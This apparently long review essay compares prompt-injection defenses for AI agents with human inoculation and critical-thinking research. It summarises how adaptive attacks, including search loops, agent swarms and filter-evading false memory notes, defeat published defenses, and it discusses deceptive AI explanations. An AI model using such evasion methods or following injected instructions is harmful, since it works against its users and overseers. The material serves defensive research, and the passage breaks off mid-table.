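In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues released a paper attacking twelve published defenses, which appeared at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2026. Three of the defenses change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three train the model on attacks. Four use a separate filter to screen the model's inputs or outputs, and two run a hidden test that an attacker supposedly can't anticipate.

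The attacks came from four families, which all use the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores how well it works on the defended model, selects the best attempts, adjusts its approach, and tries again. In the reinforcement learning attacks, the scores train an attacking model. In the search attacks, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts. Human attackers do the same by hand. The fourth family uses gradients, as attacks on images do, but Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable for text and used it on only one defense.

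The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, while the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Among the prompting defenses, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, and Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents, had success rates as low as 1% against these two defenses, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

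The 1% is not typical, however. It appears to come from a model that was already trained against prompt injection, and the static results depended heavily on the model. The table gives success rates for two other models. An adaptive attack counts as successful if any of up to 800 tries works in a given scenario, though with Gemini 2.5 Pro the median successful search took 13 to 46 tries, depending on the defense.

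| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
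| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON (hidden test) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attacks failed every time even without a defense, so a static test on that model could make any defense look perfect. Against adaptive attacks, Spotlighting lowered the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness. They expect a larger budget would raise the rates on this model. Each scenario had only one search, and results vary a lot between searches, so some of that drop may be luck.

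Tests of MELON offer a rare measure of how much knowing a defense helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for it probably came from untrusted text. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, a trial-and-error search without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defense, it wrote instructions that applied only during the first run, and success rose to 95%.

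More than 500 people also attacked the defenses in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but the organizers didn't tell them that a defense might be in place. Every scenario had at least one successful human attack, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios where it was tested. That compares many people with a single search. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

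Most individual submissions failed. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. A defense can therefore make each attempt much less likely to work and still fail against someone who keeps trying. Such a defense might work well for people who each see a deceptive message once, unless the attacker can practice on someone else first.

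Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why the original evaluations were misleading. First, researchers reused old collections of attacks, which had worked on earlier models and which anyone designing a defense could study. Second, they ran generic searches without adapting them to the defense, usually with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues consider these evaluations worse than those in image research a decade earlier.

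Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already measured the effect of the second problem. They attacked eight defenses on agents built from two small models and succeeded more than 50% of the time against each defense. One defense rewords untrusted text before the agent reads it, which scrambles the odd strings of characters that optimization tends to produce. On one model, a generic optimized attack succeeded 8% of the time against this defense, while an attack designed to survive the rewording succeeded 54% of the time. Another defense rejects text that a language model finds improbable. On the other model, the generic attack succeeded 24% of the time against it, and an attack designed to get past it succeeded 76% of the time. Zhan and colleagues had full access to the models, which few real attackers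 would have, but a tester who used only the generic attack would have judged both defenses fairly good.

### Training on known attacks

The trained defenses are the closest machine counterpart to inoculation. As in adversarial training for images, researchers train the model on example attacks and hope it will also resist attacks it hasn't seen.

That hope failed in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Their attacks succeeded every time against StruQ, which trains a model to follow only the user's request, and against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Many of the successful attacks imitated instructions from the system's operator, which the training had not taught the models to distrust.

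One reason is that the training examples were too easy. *LocalAlign* (2026) points out that defenders usually write them from templates or by hand, without searching for the attacks that the current model handles worst. Zhan and colleagues trained one of their defended models only on attacks that it had already resisted. The success rate of the original attacks fell from 56% to 12%, but adaptive attacks then succeeded more than 50% of the time. Inoculation also deliberately uses weakened arguments, and it isn't obvious that practice on these prepares people for strong ones.

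A second reason is that models learn what attacks look like instead of what makes them attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested trained defenses on harmless requests. When a harmless task came late in a prompt, where injected instructions often appear, the rejection rate rose from below 10% to as much as 90%. Accuracy fell by up to 40% on topics outside the training data. A test needs a benign condition to detect these errors.

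New attacks can expose this weakness even if nobody has optimized them. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used a classification of prompt injections to write cases unlike those in an existing benchmark. It found that none of the old cases worked on a recent model, with or without a defense. The new ones succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense and just as often against a 70-billion-parameter model trained with SecAlign. The reported rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only about 40 cases, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from SecAlign.

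In image research, the training that held up used an attacker who kept adapting to the model. OpenAI has tried this with language models on a large scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a varied group of defending models together. The attacker earned a reward for a successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting it while still completing the user's task, which discouraged them from refusing everything. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. The attacker reliably broke OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5 and found more successful attacks than human experts.

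OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it describes as its most robust model against prompt injection at the time. Wallace and colleagues still call robustness "far from solved". They also use GPT-Red to evaluate their models, so part of the measured improvement may be specific to that attacker. A course that teaches the same examples every year is more like StruQ than this kind of training. But a course can also explain why a technique misleads people, which may help with new cases more than examples alone.

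### Learning from failed attempts

An attacker who tries fifteen times may succeed more often than one who tries once by luck alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates the effect of luck from the effect of learning. Its benchmark, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to manipulate another. The attacker remembers all its earlier attempts and the responses to them, while the defender starts each attempt with no memory of the previous ones.

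In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over fifteen rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. The conference abstract gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The researchers had revised the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which partly explains the increase after the first round. A separate experiment on three scenarios is more informative. With fifteen attempts each, attackers who remembered their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those without that memory won none.

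When Jain and colleagues let defenders remember earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%. It fell to 15% when they also gave the attacker instructions suited to a continuing conversation. These figures come from 54 contests per condition and a few selected scenarios. People also remember earlier attempts, so repeated attacks on a model with no memory of them probably overstate how often a persuader would succeed by repeatedly approaching the same person.

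Jain and colleagues also tested something close to a critical-thinking prompt, a paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the paragraph cut the attacker's success rate from 41% to 26%, even though the attacker could still adapt over fifteen rounds. In two scenarios where the attacker invented an authority, successes fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. In a scenario about leaking a password, the attacker succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph. A simple prompt can evidently withstand some adaptation when it addresses the right weakness, although fifteen rounds is few by the standards of Nasr and colleagues.

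Attacks found on one model often failed on another. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences, they worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on a different one. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that tune a persuader on AI models playing the part of people, since what works on the models may not work on people.

### AI systems that build the attacks

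Adaptive attacks used to need an expert to study each defense. In *AutoDojo* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues gave most of that work to a language model. Over six rounds, the model gets a ranked list of earlier attempts with their success rates, guesses what sort of defense is in place and writes a new attempt. It isn't told which defense is in place. On an agent using GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, the filter PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 28% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, they succeeded 4.6% of the time.

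AutoDojo's success depended heavily on how precisely the user described the task. Against GPT-4o mini protected by PIGuard, it succeeded 17% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54% when the user left the action open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The attacker can then present the harmful step as another item on the list, so the text no longer looks like an intrusion.

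*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) closely resembles the earlier example of a persuader who has read the syllabus. It tested a filter that looks for suspicious wording in the notes an AI agent keeps about its own work. The researchers gave a language model the filter's list of signals and asked it to write false notes that avoided them. After each attempt, they told it whether the filter had caught the note or the note had failed to convince the agent. On every model tested, the attacker did as well as it would have without the filter. The successful notes were plain statements that a step was already complete, which the filter couldn't reject without also rejecting honest notes.

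A stronger attacker can break a defense that has already passed an adaptive test. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had sixteen AI agents work on each attack in eight teams, sharing notes and their best attempts. The agents tried to make a model take a harmless action that the user hadn't requested, so recognizing harm wasn't enough to stop the attack. When Gemini 4 Argon was the defender, attackers based on three weaker Gemini models broke essentially none of the 100 scenarios in 150 tries. An attacker based on Gemini 4 Argon broke 13% in the same number of tries and 34% in the full 320. It succeeded in 99% of scenarios against three open-weight models.

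Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google normally adds outside the model, so these success rates don't apply to the finished product. The results still show that an adaptive test can become outdated as attackers improve.

AI agents can also improve the search algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), agents combined and adjusted more than thirty existing methods. Their best algorithm, developed on unrelated models, succeeded every time against MetaSecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model, while the best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time. The algorithm needs access to the model's internal workings, so it has no direct equivalent for people. The researchers propose this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defense. Some defenders have already moved toward this standard. *APEX* (2026), which introduces a defense for AI agents, optimized a separate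 attack against each defense it compared.

### Limiting what a deceived system can do

Some defenses assume that the model will be fooled and restrict what happens next. The best known is CaMeL, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes in detail. One language model plans the work from the user's request and never sees untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't issue instructions to the first. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from and who may see it, and checks rules before every action. If a hostile email supplies a false payment address, the program has a record that the address came from an email and can refuse to use it.

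Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar systems because the agent makes its plan before it reads anything hostile, so the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the test scenarios. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with no successful attacks within its threat model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. But they warn that the evidence for such systems comes mostly from static tests, which have already misled researchers about other defenses.

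Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test of Progent, which checks each action against rules about what the agent may do. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and an attack written for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used only one weak model and one attack template, so the result is weak evidence about how Progent would fare against a determined attacker. Ma and colleagues provide better evidence. Against Progent and two similar systems, AutoDojo's success rate stayed at or below 11% for every type of task, including the open-ended ones on which filters did worst. The weakest part was a component that relies on a language model's judgment. DRIFT has such a component, and on GPT-4o mini the success rate against it rose from 2.6% under fixed attacks to 6.4% under AutoDojo.

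A different problem with these defenses is that they also block legitimate work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, noticed that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 tasks that all do, and CaMeL's performance fell sharply because it depends on its initial plan. *The Devil is in the Context* similarly found that CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks, though it had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks, but nobody had adapted the attacks to it.

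Simple checks outside the model can work well when what they protect is easy to define. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defenses against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract a few secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a program that checked each response before it reached the user let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* replaced the wording filter with a check that the agent had carried out the step, and none of the 300 adaptive attacks on GPT-4o succeeded.

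None of these systems needs to recognize deception, and a better-written attack gains little against them. Similarly, a company that requires a second person to approve large payments protects its money even if a fraudster convinces one employee. This approach is much harder to apply to beliefs, because there is no equivalent step at which somebody else can check whether a person should accept a claim.

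## Which deceptive messages have inoculation and critical-thinking studies used?

Most human defenses try to change how people judge what they read. Psychologists have been testing such defenses since 1961, nearly always on messages written or picked in advance. Some repeated arguments that had just been refuted as part of the defense, while others used arguments the defense hadn't covered. A few were the most persuasive falsehoods the researchers could find. In the studies below, nobody rewrote a message to get past the defense.

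### Refuted and unrefuted arguments

William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first inoculation experiment in 1961. They used truisms, beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as that it is good to brush your teeth often. They reasoned that people who never hear objections to a belief don't learn how to answer them. Before a strong attack on a truism, some students read a few arguments against it along with refutations, and others read arguments in its favor. The refutations gave better protection. But McGuire (1961) pointed out in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* that the attack used the same arguments the students had seen refuted.

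That second paper reports an experiment with 168 University of Illinois students, which compared attacks that repeated refuted arguments with attacks that used new ones. For each of four health truisms, McGuire prepared two defensive messages that refuted different pairs of objections. For the truism that everyone should see a doctor once a year, one message answered the objections that check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialization. The other answered the objections that they would encourage hypochondria and lead people to put off seeing a doctor until the next check-up. McGuire also wrote two attacks of about 600 words, each presenting one pair of objections as strongly as possible. The same attack could therefore repeat refuted arguments for one student and present new ones to another, so the comparison didn't depend on one text being more persuasive than the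 other.

Students rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. The average rating was 12.44 with no attack and 9.94 after an attack with no defense. The table shows the averages when the defense came before the attack.

| Defense | Attack with refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Refutations only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supporting arguments only | (nothing refuted) | 10.54 |
| Refutations and supporting arguments | 11.51 | 11.25 |

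The attack alone lowered scores by 2.50 points. Refutations prevented 89% of that drop when the attack repeated the refuted arguments, but less than 1% when it used new ones. An attacker who knew which objections a student had read about could therefore have got almost the full effect by using the other pair. When students had also read supporting arguments, about half of the drop from new objections was prevented.

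McGuire's two previous studies had found that refutations alone gave considerable protection against new arguments. In those studies the attack came two days or a week after the defense, while in this one it followed immediately. McGuire suggested that a refutation alerts people to a weakness in their belief, and that they then need time to find their own arguments.

However, Banas and Rains's 2010 meta-analysis pooled 54 comparisons and found that inoculation was about equally effective whether the attack used arguments that had already been refuted or new ones. The average effect was 0.43 in Cohen's $d$, which measures a difference between groups in standard deviations. Resistance did not grow with a moderate delay, although McGuire's explanation might suggest it would. The meta-analysis left out all of McGuire's own experiments because the papers didn't report enough statistics.

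*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 679 Dutch students. It used one of the original truisms, about the benefits of antibiotics, and a new one about the importance of investing in education. The students read the attacks two to seven days after the defense. Belief fell by an average of 2.22 points without a defense, 2.40 after supporting arguments and 1.40 after inoculation, so inoculation prevented a little over a third of the loss.

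The result depended on the topic. For education, inoculation reduced the loss from 3.04 points to 1.74. For antibiotics, where the researchers reused the 1961 texts, the loss was 1.40 points without inoculation and 1.06 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the old texts may have become less credible. Language model researchers had the same problem with old jailbreaks.

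### What a test of transfer can show

Testing people on arguments that the defense didn't cover measures transfer, or how far the protection extends beyond the material taught. It can rule out that people merely memorized answers. But like any static test, it measures average resistance across a sample of arguments, and a persuader can search for the most effective one. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than resistance to an argument chosen because it works.

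Suppose there are ten arguments that the training doesn't cover, and each persuades 50% of untrained people. Training reduces the success rate of nine to 30% and has no effect on the tenth. The average falls to 32%, which looks like excellent transfer, but a persuader who uses the tenth argument still succeeds 50% of the time.

A small test will probably miss a rare argument that defeats a defense. If one untaught argument in ten defeats it, two attacks drawn at random will both fail about 81% of the time. McGuire had two attacks per truism, which was enough to compare refuted arguments with new ones but not to search for the hardest ones to resist. A small test is more informative when protection fails to transfer to new arguments, because a persuader may then not need to search at all. Refutations alone gave no protection against McGuire's second pair of objections, so an adaptive test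 would have added little to what was known about that defense in that setting.

McGuire also warned against applying the results too widely, because they came from experiments on truisms, using written messages that students had to read. People might respond differently to friends or to an authority in the same room. Someone who already knows a belief is controversial may have more arguments ready.

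### Defenses written for a known message

Some researchers chose a persuasive falsehood from real life and then wrote a defense against it. *Inoculation theory in the post-truth era* (Compton, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes one such experiment, published by van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues in 2017. A national survey had tested false climate claims, and the one Americans knew and believed most came from an online petition. The petition claimed that more than 31,000 scientists had declared that there was no evidence for human-caused global warming.

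The experiment had 2,167 participants. Some read a brief warning that politically motivated groups try to make scientists seem divided, along with the fact that 97% of climate scientists agree. Others also read a detailed reply to the petition: some of the signatories' names were fake, such as those of Spice Girls members, many of the other signatories had no expertise in climate science, and 31,000 people would be only 0.3% of American science graduates. Without a defense, the petition reduced people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.48 standard deviations. Both the brief warning ($d = 0.33$) and the detailed reply ($d = 0.75$) gave some protection. Replications found the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects, and in one of them the protection did not decline significantly over a week.

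The petition was a harder test than a text written for the study, since it had already persuaded many people. In that respect it resembles the work of a generally optimized persuader, although the researchers selected it and did not tune it. But the order was the reverse of an adaptive test, because the defenders wrote their reply after reading the petition, and no one then revised the petition to get around the reply. A revised version could have left out the fake names and listed only people with relevant degrees.

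Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) tested a broader defense against the same petition. Their inoculation explained how campaigners use "fake experts", people who appear knowledgeable but lack expertise in the subject, and did not mention the petition itself. Without the inoculation, the petition reduced belief in global warming among strong supporters of free markets, and the inoculation neutralized this effect.

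A larger experiment produced less encouraging results. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues adapted the fake-experts lesson, added a paragraph on the safety of genetically modified food, and tested it on 3,007 Americans in 2023. Participants saw headlines that the researchers had adapted from real ones or written with help from ChatGPT, then read either an altered version of the climate petition or a similar petition about genetically modified food.

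The lesson raised the share of people who picked a headline with a reliable expert from 63.6% to 73.4% for climate and from 57.3% to 61.3% for modified food. But it didn't measurably protect people who then read a misleading article. On a four-point scale, the articles lowered the accuracy of people's beliefs by 0.087 points on climate and 0.115 on modified food. The lesson reduced this harm by an estimated 0.033 and 0.051 points, respectively, but neither reduction was statistically different from zero.

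The standard errors of these estimates are 0.032 and 0.035, so the results are compatible with anything from no benefit to complete protection. Even 3,007 people may be too few to measure a lesson's effect when a single article changes beliefs so little. Anyone planning an adaptive test on beliefs would have to solve the same problem for many messages.

The false headlines also suited the lesson unusually well, because they cited science majors, a farmer, holistic nutritionists and Americans with university degrees, who all fit the description of a fake expert. A persuader who knew about the lesson would have cited someone with better credentials. Inoculated participants were slightly less willing to click on an accurate headline about 90 Nobel laureates who considered modified food safe. Chun and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken the laureates for fake experts.

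### Games and videos that teach techniques

Refuting false claims one at a time is slow, so many researchers now teach people about manipulation techniques instead. The best-known example is *Bad News*, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player builds a fake news business and learns six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, increasing polarization, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and provoking outrage through trolling.

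Players in early tests mostly rated social media posts that the researchers had invented to illustrate these techniques. In *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020), 196 participants rated 18 fake headlines before and after playing either *Bad News* or an unrelated game. Those who played *Bad News* improved more at spotting the techniques. Invented posts are useful because participants can't have seen them before. But when the same people write the lesson and the test, the test examples are likely to match the lesson.

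*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) tested whether the effect extended to real misinformation, mostly using posts and headlines that had circulated online. In the first experiment, 1,216 players rated seven misleading posts, six of which each used a technique from the game. Average reliability ratings fell from 2.58 to 2.22 on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.37. In the second experiment, 972 players rated false headlines that used none of the techniques, and the effect was only 0.10.

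The size of that difference is uncertain because the second experiment used different players and headlines and asked about accuracy instead of reliability. McGuire's design was better in this respect because it used the same text as both a taught and an untaught attack. Neither *Bad News* experiment had a control group. In the first, ratings of real news also fell by 0.10, so the small effect on untaught headlines could reflect a general increase in suspicion.

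Effects also varied among the taught techniques, ranging from 0.12 to 0.27 for individual posts, with the largest for emotional language. Each technique had only one post, so the differences may come from the techniques or from the particular posts. Still, a persuader limited to material covered by the game would have some reason to choose the posts that players resisted least.

In *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues turned similar lessons into short videos. They tested the videos in six controlled experiments with 6,464 people, who judged invented posts, some of which used a manipulation technique. They then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements. Within a day, 22,632 users answered one question about the technique in an invented headline, and those who had seen a video recognized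 it about 5% more often than the control group. The trial showed that a brief lesson can have some effect outside the laboratory, but the question measured recognition, and people can recognize a technique and still believe the claim.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants on inoculation against emotional manipulation. Inoculation helped people identify the manipulation, but it helped them tell true claims from false ones only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

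Most studies also test people right after the lesson, as did 35 of the 42 that Lu and colleagues pooled in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023). Roozenbeek and colleagues report that the effects of *Bad News* can last up to 13 weeks if players get regular reminders. A persuader who knew when people had taken a course could wait until the effect had worn off and then use the same message.

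### Better judgment or more suspicion?

A lower rating for false posts can mean that people have become better at recognizing falsehoods, or that they trust everything less. Researchers separate these effects with signal detection theory, a method for analyzing yes-or-no judgments. Let $H$ be the share of false posts that people call false, and $F$ the share of true posts that they wrongly call false. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Discrimination, $d'$, and response bias, $c$, are then

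$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

A larger $d'$ means people are better at telling true posts from false ones. A lower $c$ means they are more inclined to call any post false.

Suppose players call 50% of false posts and 7% of true posts false before a game, and 69% and 16% afterwards. The gap grows from 43 to 53 points, which looks like better judgment. But $d'$, which measures how well players distinguish false posts from true ones, is about 1.5 both times, so they have only become more suspicious. If the posts had been less believable, and players had called 84% of the false ones and 31% of the true ones false before the game, the same increase in suspicion would have raised those figures to 93% and 50%. The gap would then have shrunk from 53 to 43 points. The choice of posts can therefore determine whether the same change in players looks like a benefit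 or a harm.

This is one form of item effect, a result that depends on the particular messages in the test. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* warns that if players initially believe the false posts in a test and doubt the true ones, greater suspicion could look like a benefit. The paper also cites evidence from Maertens and colleagues that the game raised ratings of true posts when a test had equal numbers of true and false posts, but not when most were false.

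Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues looked for another kind of item effect in *Disentangling Item and Testing Effects in Inoculation Research on Online Misinformation* (2021). Studies of *Bad News* had usually shown players the same posts before and after the game. In two experiments with 2,159 participants, the researchers varied whether the posts changed and whether players took a pretest. The pretest made no difference. The game still improved recognition of the techniques when the posts changed, but how much it helped depended somewhat on which posts the researchers used. *How to “inoculate” against multimodal misinformation* later cited work by Maertens and colleagues in which repeating the posts made no difference, so the item effect may be small.

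Researchers still disagree about whether the games improve discrimination. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes two analyses by other researchers, which found that people became more suspicious but no better at discrimination. Proponents of inoculation responded with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford notes that the 33 experiments were the proponents' own. Two months after the meta-analysis, the preregistered study *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) found no significant change in discrimination when Indian participants judged Indian headlines.

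The meta-analysis is the strongest evidence that inoculation works on average, and its size makes a chance result unlikely. It can't show how people would respond to messages designed to defeat the lessons, because pooling more experiments increases the number of participants but doesn't introduce anyone trying to write such messages. A persuader could avoid the six techniques that *Bad News* teaches, but general suspicion would be harder to evade because it applies to every message.

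### Harder tests of inoculation and training

A test can strain a defense without being adaptive, for example by using many real messages or by varying how persuasive they are. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti et al., 2023) tested six inoculations on 6,816 people. The inoculations addressed broad influences on belief, such as trust in scientists, the scientific consensus and attention to accuracy. Participants then read a series of real messages that attacked climate science or climate policy.

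The messages lowered belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations and positive feelings about climate action by 0.33. The inoculations gave almost no protection, with every estimated benefit below 0.20. In a follow-up analysis, the accuracy treatment improved people's judgment of false statements opposed to climate action by 0.11 standard deviations, but did not improve their judgment of true statements or of false statements in favor of climate action.

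Repeated exposure may have worn down any resistance the treatments created. The treatments were also more general than a reply to a known petition, which probably explains part of the difference from the 2017 experiment. These conditions are more realistic than a single familiar text, because real persuaders can send many messages and are not limited to the ones a defense answers. But nobody selected or revised the messages to defeat any of the six treatments, and a persuader who did so would have been at least as effective.

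Whether someone falls for phishing is easier to measure than what they believe. A phishing message tries to trick someone into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send harmless imitations and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, to different kinds of training or to none, and followed them through ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months.

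Trained employees clicked on deceptive messages only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. A request to update an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a supposed change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%, a difference about 17 times the average effect of training. An employer's conclusion about whether staff need a defense might therefore depend on which message it tested.

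The number of attempts mattered too. About 10% of employees clicked on a bad link in the first month, but more than half had done so at least once by the eighth. The security team had set the messages in advance and did not revise them based on who clicked. Even so, an attacker could use the results to choose which lure to send next. A persuader who kept only the best of these ten messages would already do much better than the average.

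### Accuracy prompts, questions and written reasons

Critical-thinking prompts don't teach any particular argument or technique, so a persuader can't evade them by choosing one that wasn't taught. They might therefore hold up better than inoculation against new messages, but they rely on readers being able to find a problem when they look for one.

An accuracy prompt is one of the simplest defenses. In a typical experiment, people judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline before deciding which others they would share. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy Prompts Are a Replicable and Generalizable Approach for Reducing the Spread of Misinformation*, pooled 20 of their own experiments with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10% relative to the control group and had little effect on true ones. The false headlines had actually been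 published, and fact-checkers had already debunked them. The prompt presumably works because people often share claims that they would doubt if they stopped to think. It should help much less against falsehoods that still seem plausible after a moment's thought, and a persuader could deliberately choose those.

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) asked 204 participants to judge whether statements on divisive topics were logically sound. For some, an AI system explained what was wrong with a flawed statement. For others, it turned the explanation into a question that prompted them to find the flaw. Participants judged the statements better with questions than with direct explanations or no help. The statements could mislead people, but the AI was honest and knew where the flaw was. The experiment did not test a deceptive AI, which could use the same format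 to ask leading questions.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (2025), Danry and colleagues showed 1,192 participants headlines and other statements with honest or deceptive AI-generated explanations of why each was true or false. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than a wrong label without an explanation did. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably protected, so a defense that consists only of thinking harder may fail. Logically invalid explanations were less convincing, so a careful reader could catch some of them. A persuader would weaken that protection by discarding every explanation with an obvious gap in its logic.

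The best evidence for a critical-thinking step comes from a university course. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), each student wrote a proposal for a data analysis, then received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the other four had deliberate flaws: an invented theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty interpretation of possible results and an unsuitable structure. GPT-4.1 adapted the suggestions to each student's draft, but the researchers had set the type and order of the flaws beforehand.

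The main comparison included 129 students. All had to accept or reject each suggestion, and about half also had to write a brief reason for every decision. Writing reasons lowered the acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Acceptance of sound suggestions was 81% without reasons and 86% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sound suggestions served as a benign condition and show that writing reasons did not simply make students more negative. The share of students who accepted all eight also fell, from 31% to 16%, although this could be due to chance.

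Many students wrote the required justifications without thinking very hard. Some gave the same reason for every rejection, such as "Not really necessary". Others accepted a bad suggestion on the principle that more evidence is always good, or repeated the benefits the AI had promised. An AI that knew students had to write a justification could supply a convincing one for them to copy. It could also favor the flaws that require the most background knowledge to detect. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 24-point benefit would remain if the AI did either.

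*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also examined response length as a way to encourage people to think. It asked 24 professionals to judge AI answers to 15 reasoning problems. Eight answers were correct and seven contained planted errors. The answers were short, medium or long, ranging from 42 to 150 words.

| AI answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers correctly judged | 25% | 54% | 31% |
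| Correct answers correctly judged | 72% | 81% | 80% |

Medium-length answers seemed to help people notice errors, but the evidence is weak. There were only seven wrong answers across three lengths, two or three of each, so one unusually easy problem could explain the pattern. The plausible range is 36% to 71% for medium-length wrong answers and 17% to 49% for long ones.

The errors should also have been fairly easy to catch, because the researchers changed only the final conclusion, which then contradicted the reasoning before it. Participants still missed most of the errors in short and long answers. A deceptive writer would make the reasoning support the false conclusion. If these results held up, an honest AI could give medium-length answers to help people catch its mistakes, but a dishonest one could give short answers instead.

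### Where these tests fall among the five kinds of attack

All of these experiments used fixed or nearly fixed messages. The table shows where researchers made the test somewhat harder, for example by choosing a message that had already persuaded many people or by including arguments that the defense did not cover.

| Experiment | Defense | Source of the test messages | Kind of attack |
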